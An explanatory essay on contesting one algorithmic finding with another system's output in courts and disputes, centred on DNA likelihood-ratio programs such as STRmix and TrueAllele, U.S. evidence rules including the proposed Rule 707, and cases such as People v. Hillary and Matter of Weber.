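# Using one AI system's output to contest another's decision in adversarial proceedings

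## What it means to contest one system's output with another's

Courts, banks and universities use software to reach findings about people, such as whose DNA is on a weapon, whether a borrower will repay, or whether a student cheated. A person who disputes such a finding can run a second program on the same case and use its result to challenge the first. In *People v. Hillary*, a New York murder prosecution that came to trial in 2016, a program called STRmix calculated that the DNA evidence was about 300,000 times more probable if the defendant had contributed to it than if he had not. A competing program, TrueAllele, had shown no statistical support for a match with scrapings from the victim's fingernails, which gave the defence a result to set against STRmix's. *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*, a letter by Kalafut, Curran and colleagues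 (2023), reports both results. Developers of STRmix co-wrote the letter, which takes the TrueAllele result from an email by that program's creator, Mark Perlin.

Contesting a decision differs from trying to qualify for a better one, which Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) call recourse in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. A borrower seeking recourse accepts that the bank was right to refuse her at the time, so she pays off an old debt and applies again. A borrower who contests the refusal claims that she would have repaid the loan, and looks for evidence that the bank misjudged her.

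Proceedings are adversarial when each side presents its own evidence and challenges the other's, and the decision is made by someone who gathered none of that evidence. A criminal trial is the standard example. A complaint to a bank or a university is a weaker version, because the institution often judges the challenge to its own decision. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes over algorithmic decisions to end in that kind of negotiation without reaching a court.

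The *challenged system* is the one whose output is in dispute. The *rival system* is a second one, run on the same case, whose output a party offers against the first. The *challenger* contests an output, the *proponent* relies on it, and the *decider* (a judge, jury, tribunal or official) has to choose. The challenger does not have to be the accused. In a California drug case, both programs' results pointed away from the defendant, and the prosecution attacked them.

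An ordinary witness reports what she saw or heard. An expert witness may also give opinions, because her training lets her draw conclusions that jurors could not draw for themselves. Software does not fit easily into either category. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the law professor Andrea Roth explains that American courts treat a program as a human expert's method rather than as the expert, even when the human does little more than pass on the program's result. The other side can question the human but not the program. Roth argues in a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, that the rules give litigants too few ways to test information whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose. One possible substitute for cross-examination is to show that another program, working on the same case, reached a different answer.

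### Likelihood ratios and validation

STRmix and TrueAllele are probabilistic genotyping programs that take a DNA mixture, usually left by several people on the same object, and compute a likelihood ratio (LR) for whether a particular person contributed to it. *Evaluating DNA Mixtures with Contributors from Different Populations Using Probabilistic Genotyping* gives the standard form of the two hypotheses that the ratio compares. The first is that the person of interest and some number of unrelated people contributed, and the second is that the same total number of unrelated people contributed, without the person of interest. The LR is the probability of the DNA data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. An LR above 1 favours the first hypothesis, and an LR below 1 favours the second.

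The ratio is not itself the chance that the person contributed. To get that, the decider needs a starting point, the odds on the other evidence alone:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR

Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that a man's DNA is in the mixture at 1 to 1,000. An LR of 10,000 raises those odds to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If a rival program returns an LR of 10, the odds become 1 to 100, or about 1%. Both results support the hypothesis that he contributed, but someone who trusts the first program will think it very likely and someone who trusts the second will think it very unlikely. An LR of 0.1 would count against the hypothesis and lower the odds to 1 to 10,000. So a dispute over the size of an LR can matter as much as a dispute over its direction.

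Courts sometimes describe likelihood ratios imprecisely. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Judge Bove (2026) considered a TrueAllele ratio of 11.5 trillion for DNA on a gun, and correctly explained that the mixture was that many times more likely if Anderson had contributed than if another person had. The opinion then describes a "positive" likelihood ratio as supporting his presence. A ratio supports his presence only if it exceeds 1, which makes its logarithm positive, whereas every likelihood ratio is positive in the ordinary sense. Even a huge ratio is evidence only about whose DNA is present, not about how it got there.

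The usual way to find out whether a system deserves trust is to validate it by testing it on samples that resemble the case at hand and whose true answers are known. For DNA software, a laboratory mixes DNA from known people and runs the program. A false positive is a ratio that favors including someone whose DNA is not in the mixture, and a false negative is a ratio that favors excluding someone whose DNA is. These studies can be large. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review of methods for interpreting mixtures, describes a validation study of STRmix that covered 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories.

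The requirement of resemblance is hard to meet. Roth points out in *Machine Testimony* that many studies test software under tidy conditions, while laboratories rely on it for mixtures too degraded or complicated for a human analyst. A program's record elsewhere may also be weak evidence of how a particular laboratory uses it. According to the court's *Decision and Order Renew and Reargue DNA* (2016) in *Hillary*, the New York State Police laboratory that supplied the sample had never internally validated STRmix.

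A deeper difficulty, which Roth takes from the statisticians Christopher Steele and David Balding, is that a likelihood ratio (LR) has no true value to compare it with. A laboratory can check its measurement of a chemical's concentration against the true concentration, but an LR expresses uncertainty under a set of modelling assumptions. Validation can therefore show that a program rarely implicates people who were not there, but it is much less informative about whether an LR of 10,000 should have been 1,000. Calibration tests partly address this by checking whether the strength a system reports matches how often it proves right at that strength.

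### Five uses of a rival system

The first use is rebuttal, in which the challenger offers the rival system's output to prove that the opposite of the first finding is true. The law firm Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* describes a hypothetical fraud trial in which the defence presents an AI-produced accounting report to show that the government's theory does not fit the financial data. In a similar real case, the murder trial *California v. Lopez*, the defence used TrueAllele results to argue that the DNA did not point to the defendant, and the jury acquitted him. That account comes from TrueAllele's creator in Forensic Magazine's *How to Solve a DNA Mystery*, and he does not say that the state had relied on a competing program.

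In impeachment, the challenger offers the rival's output only to show that the first source is unreliable, without asking the decider to believe the rival. In the California drug case, the prosecutor's expert, William Thompson, criticised TrueAllele by pointing to the gap between its number and STRmix's, according to *All mixed up* (Allan, Bracamontes and colleagues, 2023), a conference poster from the TrueAllele camp. Both programs' results favoured the defendant, so the gap could not prove that his DNA was on the drugs and could only make the more striking number look less trustworthy.

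How much impeachment achieves depends on who has to prove what. A criminal defendant may need only a reasonable doubt, so discrediting the prosecution's program can be enough. A refused borrower who discredits the bank's score will usually still need to show that she is a good risk to get the loan. Lawyers already impeach human witnesses with their own earlier, inconsistent statements. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Furman (2026) sets out a draft federal rule on AI evidence. Under its explanatory note, an opponent might similarly impeach a software output by showing "prior inconsistencies or specific contradiction". As Roth observes, though, the existing federal rules on impeachment apply to "witnesses", a word they use only for persons, so some of them would need rewording.

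In the third use, the challenger re-runs the challenged system with different settings and offers the new output against the old. DNA laboratories set an analytical threshold, a signal height in relative fluorescence units (rfu) below which they ignore the data. Cybergenetics, which makes STRmix's competitor TrueAllele, describes a STRmix analysis that favoured inclusion at a threshold of 75 rfu and exclusion at 10 rfu. The challenger may not need to change the settings of newer systems such as language models, which can give different outputs to the same prompt on different runs. *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?*, from the law firm McLane Middleton, raises this variability as a possible objection to such evidence.

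A rival system can also supply arguments instead of a competing answer. Algocate, a tool by Henin and Le Métayer, generates evidence for and against an algorithm's decision, which a refused loan applicant could present to the bank. Freiesleben and colleagues like the idea but think the tool is hard to use in practice, because someone must first write down every norm behind the decision in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments. Researchers on AI oversight study a more open-ended version called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. When a rival system supplies arguments, the decider does not have to trust it, provided that she can follow and check its reasons.

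The fifth use contests the rule behind the finding instead of the finding itself. An applicant shows that the bank could have used a different model that predicts default at least as well and turns away fewer people like her, so the rule that excluded her was avoidable. A related argument requires only an equally good model. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the same data and modelling process will always yield many models that perform about equally well overall but disagree about particular people. If some of these models would have approved the applicant, they argue, the bank owes her a reason for preferring the one that rejected her.

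Proponents of a system's output can also use other systems to support it. In *Anderson*, Cybergenetics ran five unaffiliated programs on the DNA profiles from the gun and the defendant, and the court counted their similar ratios in TrueAllele's favour. Roth suggests a rule that would require a second opinion from another machine for some of the prosecution's software. She writes that *Hillary* would have ended in a dismissal before trial under that rule.

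### The argument in five premises

A challenger who offers a rival's output wants the decider to reject the challenged output, or at least to give it less weight. In its full form the case for doing so rests on five premises:

1. The decider will hear the rival's output.
2. Disagreement between the two systems is evidence that the first output is wrong.
3. The rival does not share the first system's mistakes.
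4. The decider can tell which system is right.
5. The challenger can obtain the data and a system to run on them.

If premise 1 is false, the decider never sees the rival system's answer, so its quality doesn't matter. A challenger who offers a rival system's output in court also becomes its proponent, and may have to satisfy the same legal tests of reliability that she wants to apply to her opponent's system. The draft rule in Furman's report would extend those tests to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The committee chose not to move the rule forward in May 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

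If premise 2 is false, the decider learns only that programs differ. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, treats a wide gap between two programs as a warning about how far their results rest on contestable assumptions. Kalafut and colleagues reply with an analogy from the forensic scientist Charles Berger. If two forecasters disagree about tomorrow's weather, we know no more about it until we learn that one has been right on 90% of the last 1,000 days and the other on 50%. The size of the gap presumably matters too. According to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, STRmix and another program, EuroForMix, generally give ratios for mixtures within a factor of ten of each other, so a gap of that size is unremarkable.

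Freiesleben and colleagues also distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. It may be wrong about what the available data support, or it may be wrong about the person. Output from a rival system that uses the same data directly challenges the decision only on the first point. A student flagged for cheating by a detector may do better with her drafts and version history, which are new evidence about what she did, than with a second detector.

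Premise 3 concerns correlated errors, the mistakes that two systems tend to make on the same cases. If the premise fails, the rival system will often repeat the first system's error, and a challenger with a good case will have no disagreement to point to. The five extra programs in *Anderson* used profiles that the police laboratory had already produced, so contamination of the swab could have caused errors in all of them. Re-running one program under new settings is especially prone to this problem, since any fault in its basic model remains at every setting.

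Without premise 4, the decider may choose the wrong system or fall back on whichever expert sounds more confident. Both programs in *Hillary* had passed the courts' reliability tests in numerous jurisdictions, and Roth complains that those tests, on their own, do not give jurors enough to choose between them. Rebuttal depends heavily on this premise, but impeachment can sometimes do without it, because a conflict that nobody can resolve may itself be enough to create doubt.

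If premise 5 is false, there is no rival output to argue about. The software may be easier to obtain than the data. EuroForMix, for instance, is open source, but a defendant still needs the laboratory's data to use it. Someone refused a loan may not know what information the bank holds about her, let alone whether it is correct.

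## When a court will hear a machine's output

The oldest American test for scientific evidence comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., offered an expert who had judged him truthful using a blood pressure test, a forerunner of the polygraph. The trial judge refused to hear the expert. The appeals court agreed, holding that a scientific technique must have gained general acceptance in its field before a court relies on it. A challenger who offers a rival AI system's output today faces that test or one of its successors.

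### From *Frye* to Rule 702

New York is among the states that still apply *Frye*. Under that test, a program's accuracy helps get its output admitted only if scientists in the relevant field already accept the program. This favours whichever system came first. A new rival may outperform the challenged system and still be excluded because too few people in the field have used it.

The federal courts dropped general acceptance as the sole test in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The plaintiffs blamed an anti-nausea drug for birth defects. Published studies of patients had found no link, but some of the plaintiffs' experts re-analysed the data and reported one. The Supreme Court told trial judges to assess such reasoning for themselves. It suggested five factors, none decisive alone: whether the technique has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential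 error rate, the standards that control its use, and its general acceptance. The appeals court then reconsidered the plaintiffs' experts under the new factors and still excluded them.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now sets a four-part test for expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the judge or jury. Her testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data and be the product of reliable principles and methods, and her opinion must reflect a reliable application of them to the case. The fourth part is likely to matter most for software, because a program with an excellent record on two-person DNA mixtures may have almost no record on five-person mixtures like the one in dispute.

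Since 2023 the text has also stated that the proponent must show that all this is more likely than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. Furman explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, so they admitted doubtful testimony and left the jury to discount it.

The judge rules on whether the method is reliable, not whether its answer is correct. According to the note that accompanied the 2000 version of Rule 702, finding one expert reliable does not make a contradictory expert unreliable, and the rule allows competing methods in the same field. So a judge who has admitted the challenged system's output can also admit the rival's. If both programs are well validated, premise 1 probably holds.

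A rival system's output can also be useful before the jury hears anything, when the judge decides whether evidence is admissible. Under Rule 104(a), the rules of evidence do not bind the judge in that decision, except those on privilege. A challenger could therefore present the rival system's output as a reason to doubt that the challenged program handled this sample reliably, without first proving that the rival system would pass Rule 702. The judge might give the output little weight, but the burden of persuasion stays with the challenged system's proponent. The federal rules of evidence also mostly do not apply at bail, sentencing and probation hearings, and a bank or university reviewing its own decision follows its own procedure.

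### The expert who brings the output in

A rival system's output usually reaches court through an expert witness. For example, a DNA analyst runs the second program, checks its settings, and gives an opinion based partly on the result. Rule 702 covers her reliance on the program as well as her own reasoning. Rule 703 lets her rely on material that would be inadmissible by itself if experts in her field would reasonably do the same.

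The accused's right to confront witnesses further limits prosecutors. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this right bars a forensic expert from passing on an absent analyst's testimonial statements to the jury as the basis for her opinion. According to Furman, lower courts disagree about whether the expert may rely on the analyst's report without disclosing it. Because the right belongs to the accused, *Smith* does not restrict a defence expert who relies on somebody else's run of a rival program.

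Courts have much less experience with general-purpose AI systems in this role. Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) finds that the few reported decisions on AI-generated evidence show uncertainty about how the traditional rules apply. One of them is *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute over a family trust in Saratoga County, New York. The beneficiary's expert, Charles Ranson, had calculated what the trust lost because the trustee kept a property in the Bahamas instead of selling it and investing the money. He testified that he had cross-checked his figures with Copilot, Microsoft's AI chatbot. He could not remember what he had typed or say which sources Copilot had used or how it worked.

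The judge, Jonathan Schopf, then asked Copilot himself for the value of $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund from the end of 2004 to the end of January 2021. On three court computers, he got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The highest and lowest answers differ by about 0.3%, which would hardly change an award of damages, but Schopf thought that any variation made Copilot's reliability questionable. He also asked Copilot about its reliability, and the reply recommended that experts verify its calculations before anyone used them in court. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing.

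Schopf's experiment tested whether Copilot's answers were consistent but did not test their accuracy. A spreadsheet with a faulty formula would have returned the same wrong figure on all three computers. Checking Copilot's answers against the fund's published prices would have shown which, if any, was right. A better ground for the ruling is that Ranson could not explain what he had done, so nobody could repeat his check. *Weber* is a trial-level decision that does not bind other courts, and Ranson was using a second system to support his own figures, not to contest someone else's. But a challenger who relied on a chatbot in the same way would meet the same objection. She would do well to keep every prompt and answer and to record which version of the system she used.

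English courts are moving in a similar direction on disclosure. A UK judge has instructed expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI, following a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

### Output without an expert: proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 governs what witnesses say, so it is unclear whether it applies when no expert testifies. Suppose a police officer uploads a photograph to a face-recognition program and tells the jury whom the program picked out. She gives no opinion and may not know how the program works. The other side can object under Rule 901, which requires evidence that an item is what its proponent claims. The proponent can meet that rule for the result of a process by showing that the process produces accurate results. The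 standard is low, because the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that the proponent has met it.

The hearsay rule does not exclude output that a machine generates on its own, because the rule covers statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map pin placed automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay, since no person had made the assertion.

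The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the judges and lawyers who draft changes to the federal rules, proposed a new Rule 707 to deal with such cases. In May 2025, Furman, its chair, sent the recommendation to publish a draft, which went out for public comment that August. *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (National Law Review, 2025) explains that machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have had to meet Rule 702's standards for expert testimony. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

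The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. By Furman's count, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Many of the critics thought the rule would do the opposite of what the committee wanted. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which litigates for free-market causes, argued that it would probably encourage unreliable evidence, because describing how to offer machine output without an expert would lead lawyers to try. Roth answered in a comment letter, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, that "the status quo already allows this". She seems right about the present law, given how low the standard under Rule 901 is. But her answer does not fully address the worry, because lawyers may offer such evidence more often once a rule explains how.

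Other objections concerned the wording, since "machine-generated" could cover emails and faxes, and nobody could say exactly which instruments were simple. One submission to the 15 January hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) argued that judges would have to adapt terms written for human experts to models and algorithms, and urged the committee to write separate standards for machine opinions. But many outputs are presented with an expert's testimony, so a judge would have to apply one set of standards to the output and another to the expert's use of it.

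The Department of Justice and the federal public defenders disagreed about whether AI evidence offered without an expert was a problem that needed a rule. At the committee's meeting in May 2026, the department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said the problem had yet to appear in court and preferred to have no rule at all. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing it. She distinguished software that copies the contents of a phone from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or infers who knows whom. She argued that the AI tool does the work of an analyst and should have to meet the same test. Challengers and prosecutors can both use the gap in the rules, so the defenders' support for closing it suggests that they expect prosecutors to use it more.

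### The May 2026 redraft

At that meeting the committee considered three new versions. The strictest would have required an expert at trial, available for cross-examination. Members preferred the version with the loosest expert requirement. It ordinarily requires the proponent to provide an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The redraft also writes the four requirements of Rule 702 into Rule 707, requires reasonable notice to the other side, and exempts facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof, such as the committee's example of distances on Google Maps.

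Roth, who attended as a guest, welcomed the changes but wanted a "good cause" exception to the notice requirement, because a defendant may not know before trial that she will need an expert. She also took "provide" to mean that the expert would not always have to testify, since lawyers already submit experts' conclusions in writing when judges decide admissibility. That reading would make the rule much cheaper for a challenger to satisfy.

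The redraft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence." The definition, which comes from a 2020 federal statute, covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and make predictions, recommendations or decisions. It is debatable whether this covers a program like STRmix, which computes a likelihood ratio from a statistical model its developers wrote. Such a ratio is not obviously a prediction, but the draft explanatory note also describes AI as drawing inferences from existing data, which STRmix does.

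The note lists factors for judges to examine, including whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether its training data represent the relevant population, whether its output can be reproduced or audited, and whether independent evaluators have tested it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown it to be reliable. But the proponent can overcome this with expert testimony on how the system was trained and validation studies showing a low error rate. A challenger who relies on an opaque machine-learning model would therefore need good test results more than an account of its inner workings.

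The committee decided to hold a symposium at its autumn meeting instead of putting the redraft out for comment, with one panel of AI specialists and another of practising lawyers. PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* lists the meeting for 15 October 2026. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, asked the committee to look beyond admission and have the panels consider whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial if there is no expert to cross-examine.

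The rule's prospects have since worsened. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. So as of December 2026, the law that the committee set out to change is still in place. Rule 702 governs output that an expert relies on, and judges handle all other output under rules that weren't written for it.

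### Impeaching a machine by contradiction

The draft note would let an opponent impeach an AI output by inconsistency or contradiction, which it describes as "akin to Rule 806". Such notes guide judges but have less authority than the rules they explain, and this one explains a rule that does not exist yet. Still, this passage is the closest the federal rule-makers have come to describing a challenge by a rival system.

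Rule 806 deals with people whose statements reach the jury although they never testify. If a prosecutor introduces a dead man's statement, the defence cannot cross-examine him, so the rule lets the defence attack his credibility with any evidence that would have been admissible if he had testified. The defence may prove that he told a different story before or after he made the statement. The rule does not cover software today because it applies only to a "declarant", which the federal rules define as a person.

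If impeachment by inconsistent statements extended to machines, it would cover other outputs of the same system. If the defence runs the face-recognition program on the next frame of the same video and it picks out a different man, the two outputs cannot both be right, so the jury can see that the program has made a mistake without having to trust any other program. Rule 806 also applies regardless of the order of the statements, so a re-run should count even if the defence carried it out long after the original.

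The proponent has a good reply when the challenger has changed the settings. For example, a laboratory that has validated its DNA program above a certain signal threshold can argue that running it below that threshold is misuse. Likelihood ratios complicate the matter because two different ratios can each follow correctly from different assumptions.

When a witness contradicts herself, we learn something about her reliability whichever version is true. Contradiction by a second witness is informative only if that witness has some chance of being right, and the same applies to a rival system. A rival that picked faces at random would contradict the first program nearly every time, and the jury would learn nothing from it. A challenger who offers a rival's output as impeachment therefore still relies to some degree on the rival's accuracy, even if she never asks the jury to adopt its answer.

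This makes it doubtful that the sentence in the note would let a rival's output avoid the reliability test. Under the redraft, Rule 707 applies to AI evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. An expert who takes the stand only to contradict another expert is still giving expert testimony, so a rival's output offered for the same purpose would seem to need the same foundation. The note has no exemption for impeachment. A challenger could probably use it mainly to support re-runs of the challenged system and to argue that the judge should be less strict about a rival's output if the jury may use it only to assess credibility.

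Two other features of Rule 806 would fit software less well. The rule lets a party call the absent speaker, if he can be found, and question him as if on cross-examination. The nearest equivalent for software is to run the system in front of the jury with altered inputs, which requires access to it. The rule also lets the proponent support the speaker's credibility after an attack, so a proponent could answer one contradictory system with several that agree with its own, as Cybergenetics did in *Anderson*.

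### Whether both sides must pass the same test

Rule 702, as written, requires a defendant who offers a rival DNA program to show that it is reliable, just as the prosecution had to do for its own. It is unsettled whether she should have to do this when she offers the program only to raise a doubt, and whether the Constitution sometimes requires a court to hear the evidence without that showing.

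The usual argument for treating prosecution and defence alike is that a method's reliability doesn't depend on who uses it. One worry about doing so is that the defence can run several programs and present only the most favourable result. Suppose a guilty defendant can try ten programs, each with a 5% chance of wrongly excluding him, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one excludes him is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In federal cases, the defence generally has to disclose only the test results it plans to use, so the jury might hear about one program and not the other nine. Prosecutors can also try several programs, but they have a constitutional duty to hand over results that favour the accused.

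Defendants can argue from the burden of proof that their evidence should face a lower threshold than the prosecution's. If a judge thinks it 40% likely that a rival system's method is reliable, the method fails Rule 702, which requires more than 50%. Yet a juror who gave the method the same 40% could easily have a reasonable doubt about a prosecution that rests on the challenged output. Holding the defence to the prosecution's threshold therefore keeps out some evidence that ought to prevent a conviction.

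The Supreme Court has accepted a version of this argument for a defendant's own testimony, but not for a machine's output. In *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987), it held that a state could not automatically bar a defendant from testifying to memories she had recovered under hypnosis. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), an airman whose urine had tested positive for methamphetamine wanted to rebut that result at his court-martial with a polygraph he had passed when he denied using drugs. Military Rule of Evidence 707 barred all polygraph evidence, and the Court upheld it, citing the lack of consensus that polygraphs are reliable. *Rock* protected a defendant's own account of events, which Scheffer was still free to give, though he could not support it with the polygraph. A defendant who wants to offer a rival program's output is in Scheffer's position, although validation studies would give her better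 evidence of reliability than he had for the polygraph.

The difference in treatment sometimes disadvantages defendants. Roth (2016), in *Trial by Machine*, observes that at trial, where usually only defendants offer polygraphs, the state attacks them as unreliable, but it routinely uses them in hearings on whether to revoke probation.

The committee's separate draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), suggests a compromise. A party who claims that AI fabricated a recording must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. The party offering the recording must then convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. If the same approach applied to competing systems, a party with a credible rival output could make the proponent of the challenged system show more fully that the system is reliable, even if the rival output did not pass Rule 702.

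At the May meeting, committee member Shapiro objected that the deepfake draft would create an asymmetry between prosecution and defence that present law does not have. The draft assigns the burdens by who offers the evidence and who challenges it, so a prosecutor who suspected a fake alibi video would also benefit from the lower threshold. But Shapiro argued that in practice judges would often excuse the defence from giving notice, because they are reluctant to make defendants reveal their strategy.

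The draft also shows that a lower threshold helps little when no rival system works well. A party who suspects a deepfake might turn to detection software, but the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, told members that even the companies that build generative AI have found no reliable detector. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reports similar warnings from OpenAI and Meta.

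### The machine as witness and the machine as hearsay

Two law professors would change the categories instead of adjusting the threshold. In *Machine Testimony*, Roth starts from the reasons for distrusting human statements that nobody can cross-examine: the speaker may be lying, ambiguous, forgetful or mistaken. She argues that software has equivalent "black box dangers". A program's designers may have built it to mislead, its output may be easy to misread, or its analysis may be unsound. When a jury has to trust a program as it would a witness, she thinks the law should provide ways to test it, including pretrial access, impeachment and courtroom demonstrations. She also argues that a machine can be a "witness" under the Sixth Amendment, which gives the accused the right to confront the witnesses against him. For a machine, this right would mean a fair chance to impeach it.

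Roth's proposal would give a criminal defendant a constitutional basis for presenting a rival system's output, at least as impeachment. Some judges have taken the view that nobody can confront a program. Welton (2024), in the *Stanford Law Review*, tries to rebut this objection by working out which forms of confrontation would be useful against particular kinds of machine. A better objection is that a defendant may learn more from questioning the analyst who chose the signal threshold than from a second set of numbers, because the people behind a program can explain their choices and the program usually cannot. And since the Sixth Amendment protects only the accused in criminal cases, a refused borrower could not use this part of Roth's argument.

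*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum 2026), posted on the day of the Boston meeting, gives the abstract of an article by Jeffrey Bellin, of Vanderbilt. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, making them inadmissible unless an exception applied. His example of the gap in the current rules is a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If the officer had testified that a bystander made the identification, the hearsay rule would normally have kept it out. Bellin adds that the proposed federal rule "did not survive its public comment period". The committee's own account is less blunt and refers to further study.

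The committee had already doubted this approach. According to Furman's report, hearsay probably does not apply because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But a dead person can't be cross-examined either, and for that reason the law excludes their statements unless there is some special reason to trust them. A post on Pace University's advocacy blog makes the more practical objection that most hearsay exceptions assume a human speaker. For example, a court may admit what someone blurted out in shock because shock leaves no time to invent a story, but that reason does not apply to software.

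Some exceptions would fit better, such as Rule 807, the residual exception. It admits a statement that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness and is more probative than other evidence the party could reasonably obtain. A judge applying it to a rival program's output would presumably want to see validation studies, much as she would under Rule 702.

Bellin's approach would make a large difference to impeachment. Hearsay is a statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true, so a challenger who offered a different output from the same system only to show inconsistency would not be offering hearsay. If the rules counted an AI system as a declarant, Rule 806 would apply to it directly instead of by analogy.

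The exception for business records could work against challengers, however. It covers records that an organisation makes routinely, on the theory that a business has reason to keep them accurate. An insurer that runs a fraud model on every claim might get its score admitted under the exception. The claimant would find it harder to get her rival score admitted, because she obtained it for the dispute. Courts have distrusted records made for litigation since 1943, when the Supreme Court excluded a railway's accident report in *Palmer v. Hoffman*.

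## Why two DNA programs give different numbers for the same sample

When two DNA programs give different likelihood ratios for the same sample, part of the difference comes from their statistical models. The rest comes from choices people make when using the software, such as how faint a signal to count and how many people to assume were in the mixture. The California drug case illustrates both, because people behind each program later re-ran STRmix on the case data with different settings and published the results.

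### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

A forensic DNA profile covers about 20 places in a person's DNA, called loci, where a short sequence repeats. The repeat count varies between people, and each version is an allele, named for its number of repeats. Everyone inherits one allele from each parent, so someone with 11 repeats from her mother and 12 from her father has the genotype 11,12 at that locus.

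The laboratory copies the DNA many times, and an instrument sorts the copies by length. The instrument produces a chart with a peak at each length it detects, and more DNA produces a taller peak. One person's DNA gives one or two peaks at each locus, while two people's DNA can give up to four, or fewer if they share alleles. If one person left much more DNA than the other, that person's peaks will usually be taller, which helps an analyst work out which alleles belong together.

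Very small samples are harder to interpret. A human cell contains only about 6 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, according to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, and when a laboratory starts from a cell or two, chance has a large effect on which alleles it copies. An allele in the sample may produce no visible peak (drop-out), or a stray allele may appear (drop-in). Copying also creates artefacts, especially stutter: small extra peaks, usually one repeat shorter than a true allele, that can look like alleles from a second person. An analytical threshold removes many artefacts, but it also removes some true alleles with low peaks.

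Gill, Benschop and colleagues (2021) describe how software came to handle these problems in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*. The earliest programs treated each combination of genotypes as either possible or impossible. Later ones allowed for drop-out and drop-in but did not model peak heights directly. STRmix and TrueAllele belong to a newer type that makes full use of the heights.

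Both programs find their answers by simulation. The program proposes a genotype for each contributor, along with values for quantities that nobody has measured exactly, such as how much DNA each person left and how far it had degraded. It predicts the resulting peaks and compares them with the real ones. Then it changes the proposal slightly and repeats the process many thousands of times. It spends most of its time on proposals that fit well, so genotypes that explain the peaks well get large weights. Because the changes are random, two runs on the same data give slightly different answers.

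Gill and colleagues write the likelihood ratio in terms of those weights:

LR = Σ Pr(O | Sⱼ) Pr(Sⱼ | H₁) ÷ Σ Pr(O | Sⱼ) Pr(Sⱼ | H₂)

Here O is the set of observed peaks, and each Sⱼ is one possible combination of the contributors' genotypes. The weight, Pr(O | Sⱼ), is the probability of the peaks if those were the genotypes. Pr(Sⱼ | H) is the probability of that combination under each hypothesis before the peaks are considered, which depends on how common the alleles are in the population. Under H₁, the person of interest is a contributor, so any combination that leaves out his genotype has a probability of zero.

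*Probabilistic genotyping of evidentiary DNA typing results* (Perlin, 2019) gives a simple example. At one locus of a mixture, the software assigns a contributor's possible genotypes probabilities of 20% for 10,11, 30% for 11,11 and 50% for 11,12. The suspect's genotype is 11,12. If 5% of the population has that genotype, the ratio at this locus is 0.50 ÷ 0.05, or 10. If the software had given his genotype a probability of only 1%, the ratio would have been 0.2 and would have counted against his being a contributor.

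Each program multiplies the ratios from all the loci together, so small differences compound. If one program's ratio is twice the other's at each of 20 loci, their overall ratios differ by a factor of about a million. A ratio of zero at any locus makes the overall ratio zero.

### Choices that people make around the software

Riman, Iyer and Vallone, in *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, define a likelihood ratio system as the entire process of measurement and interpretation, of which the software is only one part. Two laboratories that use the same program can therefore have different systems.

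Gill and colleagues describe an exercise in which analysts in many laboratories ran STRmix on the same two samples. For one sample, all 176 results were within a factor of about 13 of each other. For the other, nine of 173 results wrongly excluded someone whose DNA was in the mixture, because the analysts had assumed one contributor too few. The other 164 ranged from about 20,000 to 4 million, and most of the variation came from settings in the separate software that reads the peaks.

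Assuming too many contributors tends to move the likelihood ratio towards 1, the value at which the evidence supports neither hypothesis over the other. This happens because an extra unknown person gives the program more ways to explain any pattern of peaks.

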